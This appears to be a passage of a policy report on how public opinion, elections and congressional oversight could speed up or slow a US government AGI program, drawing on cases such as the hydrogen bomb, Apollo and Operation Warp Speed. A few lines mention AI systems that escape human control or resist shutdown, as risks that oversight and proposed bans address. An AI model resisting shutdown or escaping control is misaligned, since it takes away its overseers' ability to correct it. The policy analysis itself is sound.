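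Opponents also did better when Congress had something specific to refuse. The supersonic airliner needed new money every year, so a change of a few dozen votes could end it. A nuclear freeze required an agreement with the Soviet Union, which Congress could not make on its own. Opponents of a publicly funded AGI program might likewise get further if they demanded that the current system pass a particular test before Congress funds the next one, instead of asking for slower AI in general. Congress would have less to refuse if private companies paid for most of the work.

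Scientists who disagreed in public made the opposition credible to politicians. The Argonne scientists could use a published number to refute a colonel, but perhaps only the people building an unreleased AI system would know what it can do.

An AGI program would also be easier to defend than these programs were, because China's AI companies are real competitors. By 1970 China still had not tested a missile that could reach the United States, and the Concorde looked like a commercial failure, so the argument that America had to hurry was getting weaker. Large investments and the jobs they created would also protect an AGI program, as they might have protected the airliner.

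These cases make public pressure look more powerful than it usually is, because they are famous for the protest they attracted. Most military technology never faced similar protest. *Stopping Sentinel* describes the public as largely silent during the 25 years when both sides built up their nuclear arsenals. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation until Congress held up money for the MX missile in December 1982. The 72-to-12 vote for Sentinel is probably a better guide to how Congress treats a new security program that few voters have noticed.

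High support in polls does not overcome this by itself. Graham concluded that public opinion influences arms control policy when 60 to 69 percent of people agree, even against powerful government agencies, and practically compels the government to act at 70 to 79 percent. By that standard, the 64 percent who say AI is developing too fast should already be having an effect. But Graham based these thresholds on decisions made before 1981, and the nuclear freeze soon became an exception despite 72 percent support.

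Public pressure strong enough to threaten a program could also speed it up. The Atomic Energy Commission tested more nuclear weapons as a test ban came closer. Managers of an AGI program who expected Congress to pause it might likewise try to finish their largest training runs first.

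## Do approaching elections make leaders hurry?

An approaching election gives leaders a reason to hurry anything that voters will see and like before they vote, but it is less certain that leaders act on it. Economists have looked for this effect mostly in government budgets, and in established democracies they have found much less of it than the theory predicts. The evidence from large technology programs is mixed. The 1960 presidential campaign added to the pressure for more American missiles, but the Apollo moon program did not follow the election calendar. In 2020 a safety rule helped prevent President Trump from presenting a COVID-19 vaccine before the vote.

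### Why an election might speed a program up

The economist William Nordhaus set out the best-known theory in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). In his model, voters judge a government by unemployment and inflation, and they remember recent months best. A government can lower unemployment quickly by spending more or making borrowing cheaper, and the resulting inflation appears later. A leader who wants another term therefore stimulates the economy shortly before the election, and inflation rises afterward. An essay from the Independent Institute, a think tank, suggests that Nordhaus may have got the idea from watching President Nixon's re-election campaign. Nordhaus (1989) later traced the theory to the facts that voters care about the economy and politicians care about power.

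A hurried AGI launch could have the same timing. People could use the new system at once, but the harm from a skipped test might not appear for months.

In Nordhaus's model, voters fall for the same trick at every election, which many economists found implausible. Rogoff and Sibert, in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, showed that a cycle can arise without gullible voters, as long as the government temporarily knows more than they do, for example about how well it is providing for national defense. They also found that leaders distort policy least when their private information is extremely favorable or extremely unfavorable. An AGI program might work the same way. Leaders with a breakthrough would not need to rush a demonstration, and leaders of a failing program would have little to demonstrate, so the temptation to rush would be strongest for those in between.

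Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) applied this reasoning to taxes and spending. Voters want a competent government but cannot observe competence directly. Before an election they see their taxes and the services they receive, but not yet the results of long-term investment. A competent leader can offer low taxes and generous services while cutting investment less than an incompetent one would have to, so a burst of visible spending is believable evidence of competence. Such a shift toward visible benefits shortly before an election is called a political budget cycle. In an AGI program, the visible service would be a new capability that people could try, and the investment would be months of testing.

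Visibility also helps explain why governments neglect some things that voters value. For each public good, Mani and Mukand (2007), in *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, assumed that

z = τ + e + ε

The outcome voters see (z) is the sum of the government's ability (τ), the effort and money it puts in (e), and everything else that affects the outcome (ε). Voters try to work out τ from z, and the more ε varies, the less they can learn about τ from z. If the variance of ε were four times as large for AI safety as for new AI capabilities, an extra unit of effort on safety would improve the government's reputation only a quarter as much as the same effort on capabilities, even if voters cared about both equally.

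Voters may struggle to judge a public good because they cannot easily observe the outcome, or because many things besides the government affect it. Malnutrition is harder to see than famine, for example, and literacy depends partly on parents and teachers. AI safety has both problems. Nobody sees the accident that a test prevented, and a year without accidents might be due more to luck than to the government.

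Mani and Mukand's main example is India, which has prevented famines since independence but has done badly at reducing persistent hunger. In their model, more democracy at first strengthens the bias toward visible goods, because leaders depend more on their reputations. Beyond an intermediate level of democracy the bias shrinks, which fits the fact that highly democratic countries do not neglect health and education. Voters' expectations also matter in the model. If American voters came to expect published safety tests from an AGI program, a government without any might look incompetent.

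### Do leaders time their budgets?

Nordhaus's own evidence for an election cycle looked good for the United States but mixed for other countries. Later researchers compared many more countries, and several found that governments ran larger deficits around elections. Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies*, found the same pattern, but it disappeared when they removed new democracies from the sample.

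One explanation, proposed in *Where Does the Political Budget Cycle Really Come From?* (Brender and Drazen, 2003), is that voters in new democracies lack experience with elections, or lack information that voters elsewhere use to spot manipulation. But *Electoral Fiscal Policy in New, Old, and Fragile Democracies* (Brender and Drazen, 2007) reported that even voters in new democracies do not reward election-year deficits, so leaders there may be spending money on a tactic that doesn't work.

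These findings count against the acceleration hypothesis, but they apply imperfectly to AGI. A leader could move money from testing to launches without changing the deficit, and that kind of shift is closer to what Rogoff described. Voters in established democracies also have long experience of judging budgets, with help from many economists and journalists. They would have no experience of judging an AGI program, so they might be as easy to impress as voters in a new democracy.

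### Do voters reward prevention?

Natural disasters are a good way to study whether voters reward caution, because researchers can estimate how much damage preparation prevents. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Over the two decades they covered, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them, for example through flood control.

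Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. By the researchers' estimate, about $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. Increasing it by 1 percent over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar was worth about $15 in total, after adding savings in later cycles and allowing for interest and for flood defenses wearing out. That figure is an average, and the next dollar might save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

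The paper's title refers to short-sighted voters, but its tests suggest that who received the money mattered more. Direct payments, such as those to farmers who had lost crops, won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over the last three years, which would be unexpected if voters cared only about the recent past. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved the credit was probably not the main reason preparedness went unrewarded.

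This weakens the parallel between disaster relief and an AGI launch. A launch might impress people without giving them any money, and this evidence suggests it would then win few votes. A leader would have a better chance of winning votes with something people received individually, such as free use of the system or a payment from its profits.

Prevention is also neglected outside the United States. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French mayors who sought another term between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered a mayor's chances of re-election. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for having them. They did reward investment spending and lower debt.

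People may nonetheless want more prevention than their votes suggest. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) noted that Healy and Malhotra had measured election results, not what people wanted. In their own 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent chose relief. Most respondents still favored prevention after reading ten reasons to prefer relief, and they favored hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. The researchers also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

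The ballot measures suggest that people mean it when they say in surveys that prevention matters, even though that is easy to say. The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. News outlets cover relief because it follows a disaster, but they don't cover a new flood wall. Politicians may also misread what people want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, drawing on a 2022 study, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than about preparedness.

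If that explanation is right, a president who delayed an AGI launch for more tests could win credit by telling people about the tests and their results. That would be harder if the results were secret, or if an opponent called the delay a gift to China.

### An invented launch decision

Suppose a president must decide whether to launch a new AGI system shortly before an election or wait until after it. A launch that goes well adds 6 points to the president's margin over the opponent, and an accident that voters see before the election subtracts 40. These numbers are invented, only to illustrate what the decision depends on.

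If 5 percent of such launches fail visibly in time, the expected change in the margin is

0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 40 = +3.7 points

If 20 percent do, it is

0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 40 = −3.2 points

The break-even point is about 13 percent. Below it, the launch helps the president on average, and above it the launch hurts.

Only accidents that happen before the vote enter this calculation. If 20 percent of launches end in an accident but three-quarters of those accidents happen after the election, only 5 percent of launches fail visibly before the vote, and the president still expects to gain 3.7 points by launching. A launch late in the campaign leaves less time for an accident before the vote, so a president might rush a system that was nearly ready in October but hold back one that was ready in March.

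Changing the other numbers matters just as much:

| Assumption | Gain if it goes well | Cost of a visible accident | Launches that fail visibly in time | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 40 | 5% | +3.7 |
| More visible failures | 6 | 40 | 20% | −3.2 |
| Voters dislike the speed | 0 | 40 | 5% | −2.0 |
| Accidents barely matter to voters | 6 | 2 | 20% | +4.4 |

If voters dislike speed itself, as polls suggest many do, the 6-point gain disappears, and even a launch without problems might lose votes. But the 40-point loss could also be an overestimate. If minor accidents changed as few minds as the hacking incidents of summer 2026 did, only the prospect of a serious accident would do much to deter leaders from hurrying.

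A president also cares more about winning than about the average margin. If reliable polls show the president 5 points behind, waiting means losing. A launch with an 80 percent chance of a 1-point win and a 20 percent chance of visible failure would then be the better choice, even though it lowers the expected margin. A president 3 points ahead would do better to wait, because a launch could only put the win at risk. Real polls are less reliable, but trailing leaders would still have more reason than popular ones to gamble on a launch.

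### The missile gap, 1957–1961

A challenger can also push for speed, and at less risk than a president. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the United States fall behind in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

The missile gap actually favored the United States. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range launchers to between 10 and 25, and the Soviet Union probably had only about four. Eisenhower had always doubted the gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found so few missile bases, but he would not publish the photographs. As in Rogoff and Sibert's model, the government knew more than the voters, but it could not use that information to defend itself.

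Eisenhower resisted demands for a crash missile program, and in 1959 he cut back the B-70 bomber program. The Constitution barred him from a third term, but his vice president, Richard Nixon, was running to succeed him in 1960. Nine days before the election, with Nixon in a close race in California, the administration promised about $155 million more for the B-70 program, which employed many people in the state.

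Kennedy won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, so the missile gap, like many other issues, may have decided the election. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but the next month Kennedy still asked Congress to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs. He had other reasons to want these missiles, including their ability to survive a surprise attack, and the armed forces and many in Congress wanted them too. But slowing down would have been awkward for a president who had just campaigned on the claim that the country was falling behind. Fear of a similar accusation seems to have helped produce the Sentinel missile defense system before the 1968 election.

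A claim that China was ahead in AGI could work the same way. The challenger would not have to run the program or answer for its accidents. The claim might work even if voters didn't believe it, because a president who expected the attack could speed up the program to prevent it. However, Republicans' talk of a race with China seems to have won them little in the 2026 midterms, which is a reason to doubt this.

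### Apollo, 1961–1969

In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, Kennedy called for the United States to land a man on the moon by the end of the decade. NASA expected a landing in 1967 at the earliest, too late to help him in the 1964 election. Any votes he hoped to gain from the program by then would have to come from the promise and from smaller successes along the way, such as John Glenn's flight into orbit in February 1962.

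On November 21, 1962, two weeks after the midterm elections, Kennedy met NASA's head, James Webb, to discuss the agency's budget, including whether to request about $400 million more to bring the moon landing forward. In the recorded meeting, Kennedy asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb replied that it was one of them. Kennedy told him it had to be first, because the point was to beat the Soviet Union. Otherwise, he said, the country should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space."

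Kennedy wanted speed, but he talked about beating the Soviet Union, not his next election opponent. The two motives are hard to separate, since voters might have punished him for losing to the Soviets. He did not request the extra money, so there was a limit to what he would spend on the race with them.

By September 1963 the moon landing had slipped further. Kennedy asked Webb whether it would happen while he was in office if he won a second term, and Webb said it would not. Two days later, Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together. He had already suggested cooperation to the Soviet leader in 1961, and relations had improved after the test ban treaty in August 1963, so the timing alone doesn't show that he lost interest because a successor would get the credit.

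The public was not demanding speed either. The historian Roger Launius found in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003) that polls in the 1960s seldom showed a majority who thought the moon program was worth its cost. The main exception was around the time of the landing. A program can evidently move fast for years without majority support for its price, as long as most voters care more about other things and Congress keeps paying.

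In January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad test killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA flew no crews for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, but Congress did not cancel the program, and Apollo still met Kennedy's deadline. This suggests that a fatal accident need not end a program that voters see as a national race. But an AGI accident could harm people who, unlike the astronauts, had not knowingly accepted the risk.

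The moon landing came in July 1969, eight months after one presidential election and more than three years before the next. Nixon, who had lost to Kennedy in 1960, was president by then and telephoned the astronauts on the moon.

### Operation Warp Speed, 2020

The clearest attempt to beat an election deadline was Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration began in May 2020 to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It saved time mainly by paying companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. President Trump, who was running for re-election, said repeatedly that a vaccine might be ready before the vote on November 3.

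On October 6 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans can use a vaccine, published its standard for emergency authorization. Companies had to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, to catch delayed side effects. White House officials had been holding up the guidance, so the FDA published the requirement in papers for its outside advisers. Trump called it a "political hit job" because it made authorization before the election harder.

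The two-month rule made it impossible to authorize a vaccine before the vote. Pfizer, whose vaccine was furthest along, could not meet the rule until the third week of November. On November 9, six days after Trump lost, the company announced that its vaccine worked, and the FDA authorized it on December 11. Even without the rule, an earlier authorization would have required an earlier look at the data, because Pfizer had no public results before election day.

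Trump's wish to finish before the vote fits the acceleration hypothesis, but the election was not his only reason to hurry. COVID-19 was killing hundreds of Americans a day, so the program would have been worth speeding up even without an election. The hurry also did not eliminate the large trials, because the president did not control every step. The FDA had the legal authority to authorize vaccines, and in September nine vaccine makers publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective.

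Voters' dislike of haste probably strengthened the regulators. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would definitely or probably get a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September. A vaccine that people refused would have been little use to the companies or the president. This resembles the version of the invented example in which speed wins no votes, except that here people could reject the product as well as the leader.

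A state AGI program might lack these safeguards. No US agency can block the release of a finished AI system as the FDA can block a vaccine, and companies building AGI under contract would depend on the government for income. Individuals could not refuse an AGI system that the government used for defense or research. A rule requiring a fixed testing period before each release would still be a practical way to protect a program from election pressure, especially if Congress set it years before anyone knew which party it would inconvenience. The FDA published its two-month standard four weeks before the 2020 election, so Trump could easily portray it as an attack on him.

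### Leaders who cannot run again

A leader who cannot run again has less to gain from a popular launch, but also less to lose from a disaster. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) bears on which effect is stronger. It combines records of term limits in 177 countries from 1816 to 2001 with data on conflicts between states to test whether leaders' fear of losing office explains why democracies almost never fight each other.

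Evidence from Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi suggests that the prospect of re-election helps keep democracies at peace with each other. As they summarize the findings in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (2017), two democracies are as likely to fight as other pairs of countries if at least one of them has a binding term limit. In democracies that allow two terms, conflict is also more likely during a leader's second term. This second comparison is useful because it does not depend only on differences between countries with and without term limits. But second-term leaders also differ in other ways, since they have more experience and have already won re-election.

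If an AGI program resembles a war, elections restrain leaders from taking risks, and a second-term president would be more willing to race. But voters understand the harm a war does and usually know who started it. An AGI program's dangers might not become apparent until after the leader had left office. In that case, an election would do little to restrain even a first-term president.

Elections may also encourage leaders to rush for visible results. *Reelection or term limits?*, which applies Rogoff's model to term limits, describes elections as a trade-off for citizens, because they help voters keep a competent leader but also give leaders a reason to distort policy to look competent. A term limit could therefore make a president less eager to rush a demonstration or other visible milestone, but also less afraid of an accident.

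A second-term president still has some electoral incentive because the party must face voters. Suppose the president in the invented example cares half as much about the party's margin as about a personal one. The expected gain from a launch with a 5 percent chance of visible failure falls from 3.7 to 1.85 points, and the expected loss from one with a 20 percent chance falls from 3.2 to 1.6. The president still has an electoral reason to proceed with the first launch and avoid the second, but it is weaker, so the president's own beliefs, advisers and fear of a foreign rival would matter more. Eisenhower's record fits this. He resisted the crash missile program he thought unnecessary, but found money for a bomber when it might help his vice president.

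Donald Trump cannot run in 2028, but Republicans will have to defend his record, and their candidate may want either a success to celebrate or distance from an unpopular technology. Trump might also want to launch AGI before he leaves office in January 2029, so that he gets the credit instead of his successor. He would still have about ten weeks in office after the election, when an accident could no longer make his party lose the presidency.

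## Does legislative oversight slow such programs or speed them up?

Legislative oversight can slow a program or speed it up. Congress ended the supersonic airliner by refusing to pay for it. But in 1949, members of the committee that oversaw America's nuclear program pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of the government's scientists. The Congress that meets in January 2027 would struggle to pass a law slowing AI, because President Trump can veto it. Congress could more easily deny money to a government AGI program.

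### The tools and their effect on pace

The US Congress usually authorizes a program in one law, which can also set rules for it, and appropriates money for it in another, normally for one year at a time. Committees can then monitor the program through hearings, subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) and required reports.

| Tool | How it could slow a program | How it could speed one up |
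|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Require tests before each launch | Set a deadline |
| Appropriations | Refuse money for the next stage | Add money the president did not request |
| Hearings | Expose a danger in public | Embarrass officials for falling behind a rival |
| Subpoenas | Uncover a failed test | Uncover a delay |
| Reporting duties | Warn opponents before a decision | Draw attention to missed milestones |

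Only authorization and appropriations can change the pace directly. The other tools produce information, which matters if someone acts on it. Congress can strengthen a reporting requirement by making the executive wait between reporting and acting. For example, the president must notify Congress of a large arms sale 30 days in advance, or 15 days for close allies. As of 2025, Congress had never passed a law to block a sale during that period, though objections had persuaded presidents to change some sales. A similar wait before the release of an AGI system would guarantee little more than a short delay.

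The effect of legislative oversight depends heavily on what happens if Congress does nothing. Banning an AGI program takes a new law, so a deadlocked Congress would let the program continue. But yearly funding runs out unless Congress renews it. Congress often avoids a gap by passing a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near last year's level and usually bars new projects. A budget dispute could therefore delay an AGI program's next data center even if nobody in Congress objected to it.

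Laws also work only if the executive obeys them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the Trump administration has refused to follow some directions from the defense act of December 2025, or has denied that Congress can limit its power. The article argues that Congress then has to fall back on its control of funding, investigations or impeachment.

Congress might find private contractors easier to question than the administration. According to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*, investigators may turn to companies if the administration withholds documents and witnesses, because companies risk more by refusing. A state AGI program that ran on contracts would be more exposed to such inquiries than one inside a government laboratory.

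### Why legislators wait for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways of overseeing an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely check a sample of the agency's work for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create rules that let citizens and interest groups complain to the agency, the courts or Congress, and step in when someone complains.

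McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, over routine inspection. Inspection takes up time on decisions that bother no one, and because it covers only a sample, it can miss decisions that bother someone. A complaint leads a legislator to an unhappy voter who may be grateful for help and has already done much of the work of finding the problem.

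Legislative oversight that relies on outside complaints works better for late benefit payments than for AGI. Someone outside the agency has to notice the problem in time to fix it. Few outsiders could see inside a state AGI program, and a complaint about a system that had already escaped human control might come too late.

Routine inspection would suit an AGI program better, but legislators may get little credit for it. *Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (Zegart and Quinn, 2010) found that overseeing the spy agencies earns legislators few votes. Most voters pay little attention to it, few interest groups organize around it, and committee members can tell constituents little about their work.

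Unlike intelligence policy, AI policy already has well-funded lobbies and many voters who want new laws. That gives legislators a reason to talk about AI, but not necessarily to spend weeks reading test results. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place, according to Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

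The investigations that lawmakers announced after the midterms look more like fire-alarm oversight. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected lawmakers' statements about what they planned to investigate. In late November, most concerned Nvidia, including how its advanced chips had reached China and Trump's part in the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Others concerned Google's treatment of schools that turn off AI for students, and technology companies' work for the Department of Homeland Security. These may all be worth investigating, but they have little to do with how fast anyone is developing AGI.

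### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

Close oversight doesn't always restrain a program, because the legislators who know it best may want more of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the US nuclear program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", whereas during the war only a few members of Congress had known about the Manhattan Project. By 1949 the chairman of the committee was Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat who had sponsored the act.

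On September 23, 1949, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than most American experts had expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the Commission's five members, and several physicists, including Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945, but nobody yet knew how to make one work.

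The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. The eight members who met at the end of October all opposed a crash program, though they gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of working within five years if the country made a concerted effort. Building it could mean making fewer atomic bombs, because it would need tritium, a form of hydrogen that came from the same reactors as the plutonium for atomic bombs. The members also thought that America's atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack.

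The scientists' strongest objection was moral, that a weapon with no limit on its power would mainly be useful for killing civilians. Six of them wrote that the country should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. On November 9 the Commission told Truman that three of its five members opposed going ahead.

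McMahon thought the scientists were badly wrong. He pressed Truman in person and in letters, arguing that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. Because his committee received secret briefings, he could answer the scientists' arguments in detail while most of Congress did not know there was a decision to make.

Then another member of the committee, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, made the issue public. On November 1, he took part in a television debate about atomic secrecy. While arguing that scientists could not keep secrets, he disclosed that American scientists were trying to build a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the early ones. Few people noticed until The Washington Post reported his remarks on November 18. Truman was angry about the leak, and politicians and journalists were soon debating a choice he had hoped to make privately.

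Truman asked three officials for a recommendation: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed a crash program. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb.

The three officials met Truman on January 31, 1950, for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, and they said it could. When Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, Truman cut in. He said he might have reviewed the matter quietly if Senator Johnson had not spoken, but that after so much talk in Congress and elsewhere he had no real alternative. That day he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

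This account of the meeting comes from Lilienthal's diary. Truman may have exaggerated the pressure from Congress to soften a disappointment for a colleague. He would probably have approved the bomb anyway, since the military wanted it and Acheson had come to support it. But pressure from Congress made it harder to wait. Lilienthal had wanted a review of the country's whole nuclear policy before the decision, but Truman ordered a review the same day he decided, too late to affect the outcome.

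The decision also did not determine when the bomb would be ready, because the design scientists had in mind in 1950 turned out not to work. Congress had helped get more people working on the problem sooner, but they still needed a better design, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found only in 1951. The first full test took place on November 1, 1952, three days before a presidential election, but the government said nothing about it until after the vote.

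An AGI committee could develop the same habits. Its members would hear detailed secret reports of Chinese progress, and anyone who slowed the American program would risk being blamed if China built AGI first. The danger of losing control of AGI might seem more speculative to them as long as no system had done serious harm. Legislators who already thought AGI was important to national security would also be more likely to ask to join.

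### Contracts and home districts

Legislators also like programs that employ their constituents, so a contractor can make a program harder to cancel by buying parts in many places. When President Obama tried to end production of the F-22 fighter in 2009, its maker, Lockheed Martin, had suppliers in 44 states. The Senate Armed Services Committee added $1.75 billion for seven more planes that the Pentagon had not asked for. The full Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the money, but only after Obama threatened a veto.

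Obama and his defense secretary were both willing to fight to end F-22 production. If a president wanted to continue an AGI program, legislators with contracts in their districts would be on the president's side, and opponents would find it much harder to end the program. Some politicians already see AI as a source of local business. At the April roundtable, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

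Contracts may do more to protect a program from cancellation than to speed it up. A supplier in Ohio loses little if the government takes six more months to test a system, as long as the orders keep coming. Data center contracts could even hurt a legislator, because many voters don't want data centers nearby and the centers employ few people once construction ends. Research grants to local universities would be safer politically.

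### What Congress has done about AGI

Congress has already told the Pentagon to plan for AGI. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that the annual defense act Trump signed in December 2025 creates a steering committee of senior national security officials to set AGI policy. The act gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to form this AI Futures Steering Committee and requires a report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The report could support either speed or caution. These provisions do not require the Pentagon to wait for Congress's agreement before acting.

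The same act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress whenever it waives its own safeguards for developing autonomous weapons, and to say why and for how long. Toh pointed out that this makes the waivers more visible but does not limit them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence would affect the pace of such programs far more. The ban would cover systems that can surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, according to Common Dreams.

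The length of the pause would depend on the new regulator, which would have to write safety rules before the pause could end. A president who disliked the pause could appoint officials who would quickly write weak rules, while one who liked it could let the regulator take years. If the ban defined superintelligence as a system that both surpasses human thinking and can resist a shutdown, a developer could argue that a superintelligence unable to resist a shutdown was legal. Unless the ban also covered federal agencies and their contractors, it could stop private development while a state AGI program continued.

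Congress has not authorized the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as Representative Lori Trahan complained in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Congress did not write the group's instructions, and the next president could dissolve it immediately.

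Congressional authorization would make the task force more durable but not necessarily more cautious. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that Trump ranked addressing public concerns below staying ahead of China and keeping AI's economic benefits. If Congress wrote those priorities into law, a later president would find it harder to slow down.

### What the new Congress could do

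Democrats have announced plans ranging from requesting information to stopping AI development. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that they were preparing many bills on AI and data centers. Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the party could not wait until 2028 to put safeguards on AI in place.

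Democratic committee leaders in the House have already taken the mildest step by asking five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is likely to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety. Representative Adam Smith, the likely chair of House Armed Services, wants to bring back a subcommittee for oversight and investigations, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. More staff would make routine inspections possible if members wanted them.

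Other proposals would affect pace more directly. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before companies release a system. Barrientos reports in *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath* that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a plan to let the government intervene when a model fails its tests. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be the party's priority on "Day 1", and that Casar replied "Yes!"

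Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue AI developers over some kinds of harm. The threat of lawsuits might make companies more careful, but it could have less effect on a government AGI program, because American courts often protect contractors who followed the government's specifications.

Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats, who won 56 seats, would need at least four Republicans to pass any of these bills. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats had won at least 259 House seats by late November. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

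Some legislators want the government's standards agency to write safety rules, while others would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as banks do. Barrientos cites analysts who expect Trump to veto any bill he thinks would slow the release of AI models. A general pause is therefore very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029, unless an accident changes many Republicans' minds.

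Narrower measures have a better chance of passing. Bills that would require a way to shut AI systems down, or even ban superintelligence, have some support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats could also attach rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defense act.

Congress can also respond to voters without slowing AI. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure projects. The bill would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers. Companies might build data centers sooner if the new procedures were faster, and they might face fewer complaints about electricity bills.

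If the government asked Congress to fund a state AGI program, Democrats would have much more power over its pace. They could refuse the money, or make it depend on safety tests, without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump could veto a spending bill with that condition, but a veto would not give him the money. He might instead try to get private companies to pay, or to use his existing powers under the Defense Production Act.

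Democrats might refuse for reasons other than safety. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, attacked the administration's purchase of shares in technology companies as "socialism" at a January 2026 hearing (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). Republicans may have their own demands. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired that hearing, opened it by saying that federal rules on AI had to keep America in the lead.

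A president could also win Congress over by presenting AGI as a matter of national security. Congress has long deferred to presidents on foreign policy, but Homeland Security News Wire's *After Good Faith* argues that the war with Iran and Trump's treatment of the intelligence agencies will probably end that deference. Democrats who distrust Trump's account of the Chinese threat would be less willing to fund an AGI race with China.

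### Designing oversight into the project

Two reports from 2025 propose building oversight into a government project before it begins. One is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, published after more than 100 interviews with specialists. Harris and Harris accept that checks and balances "slow down progress", but they want them in place from the start because a few people in control of a superintelligence might be able to escape ordinary democratic limits.

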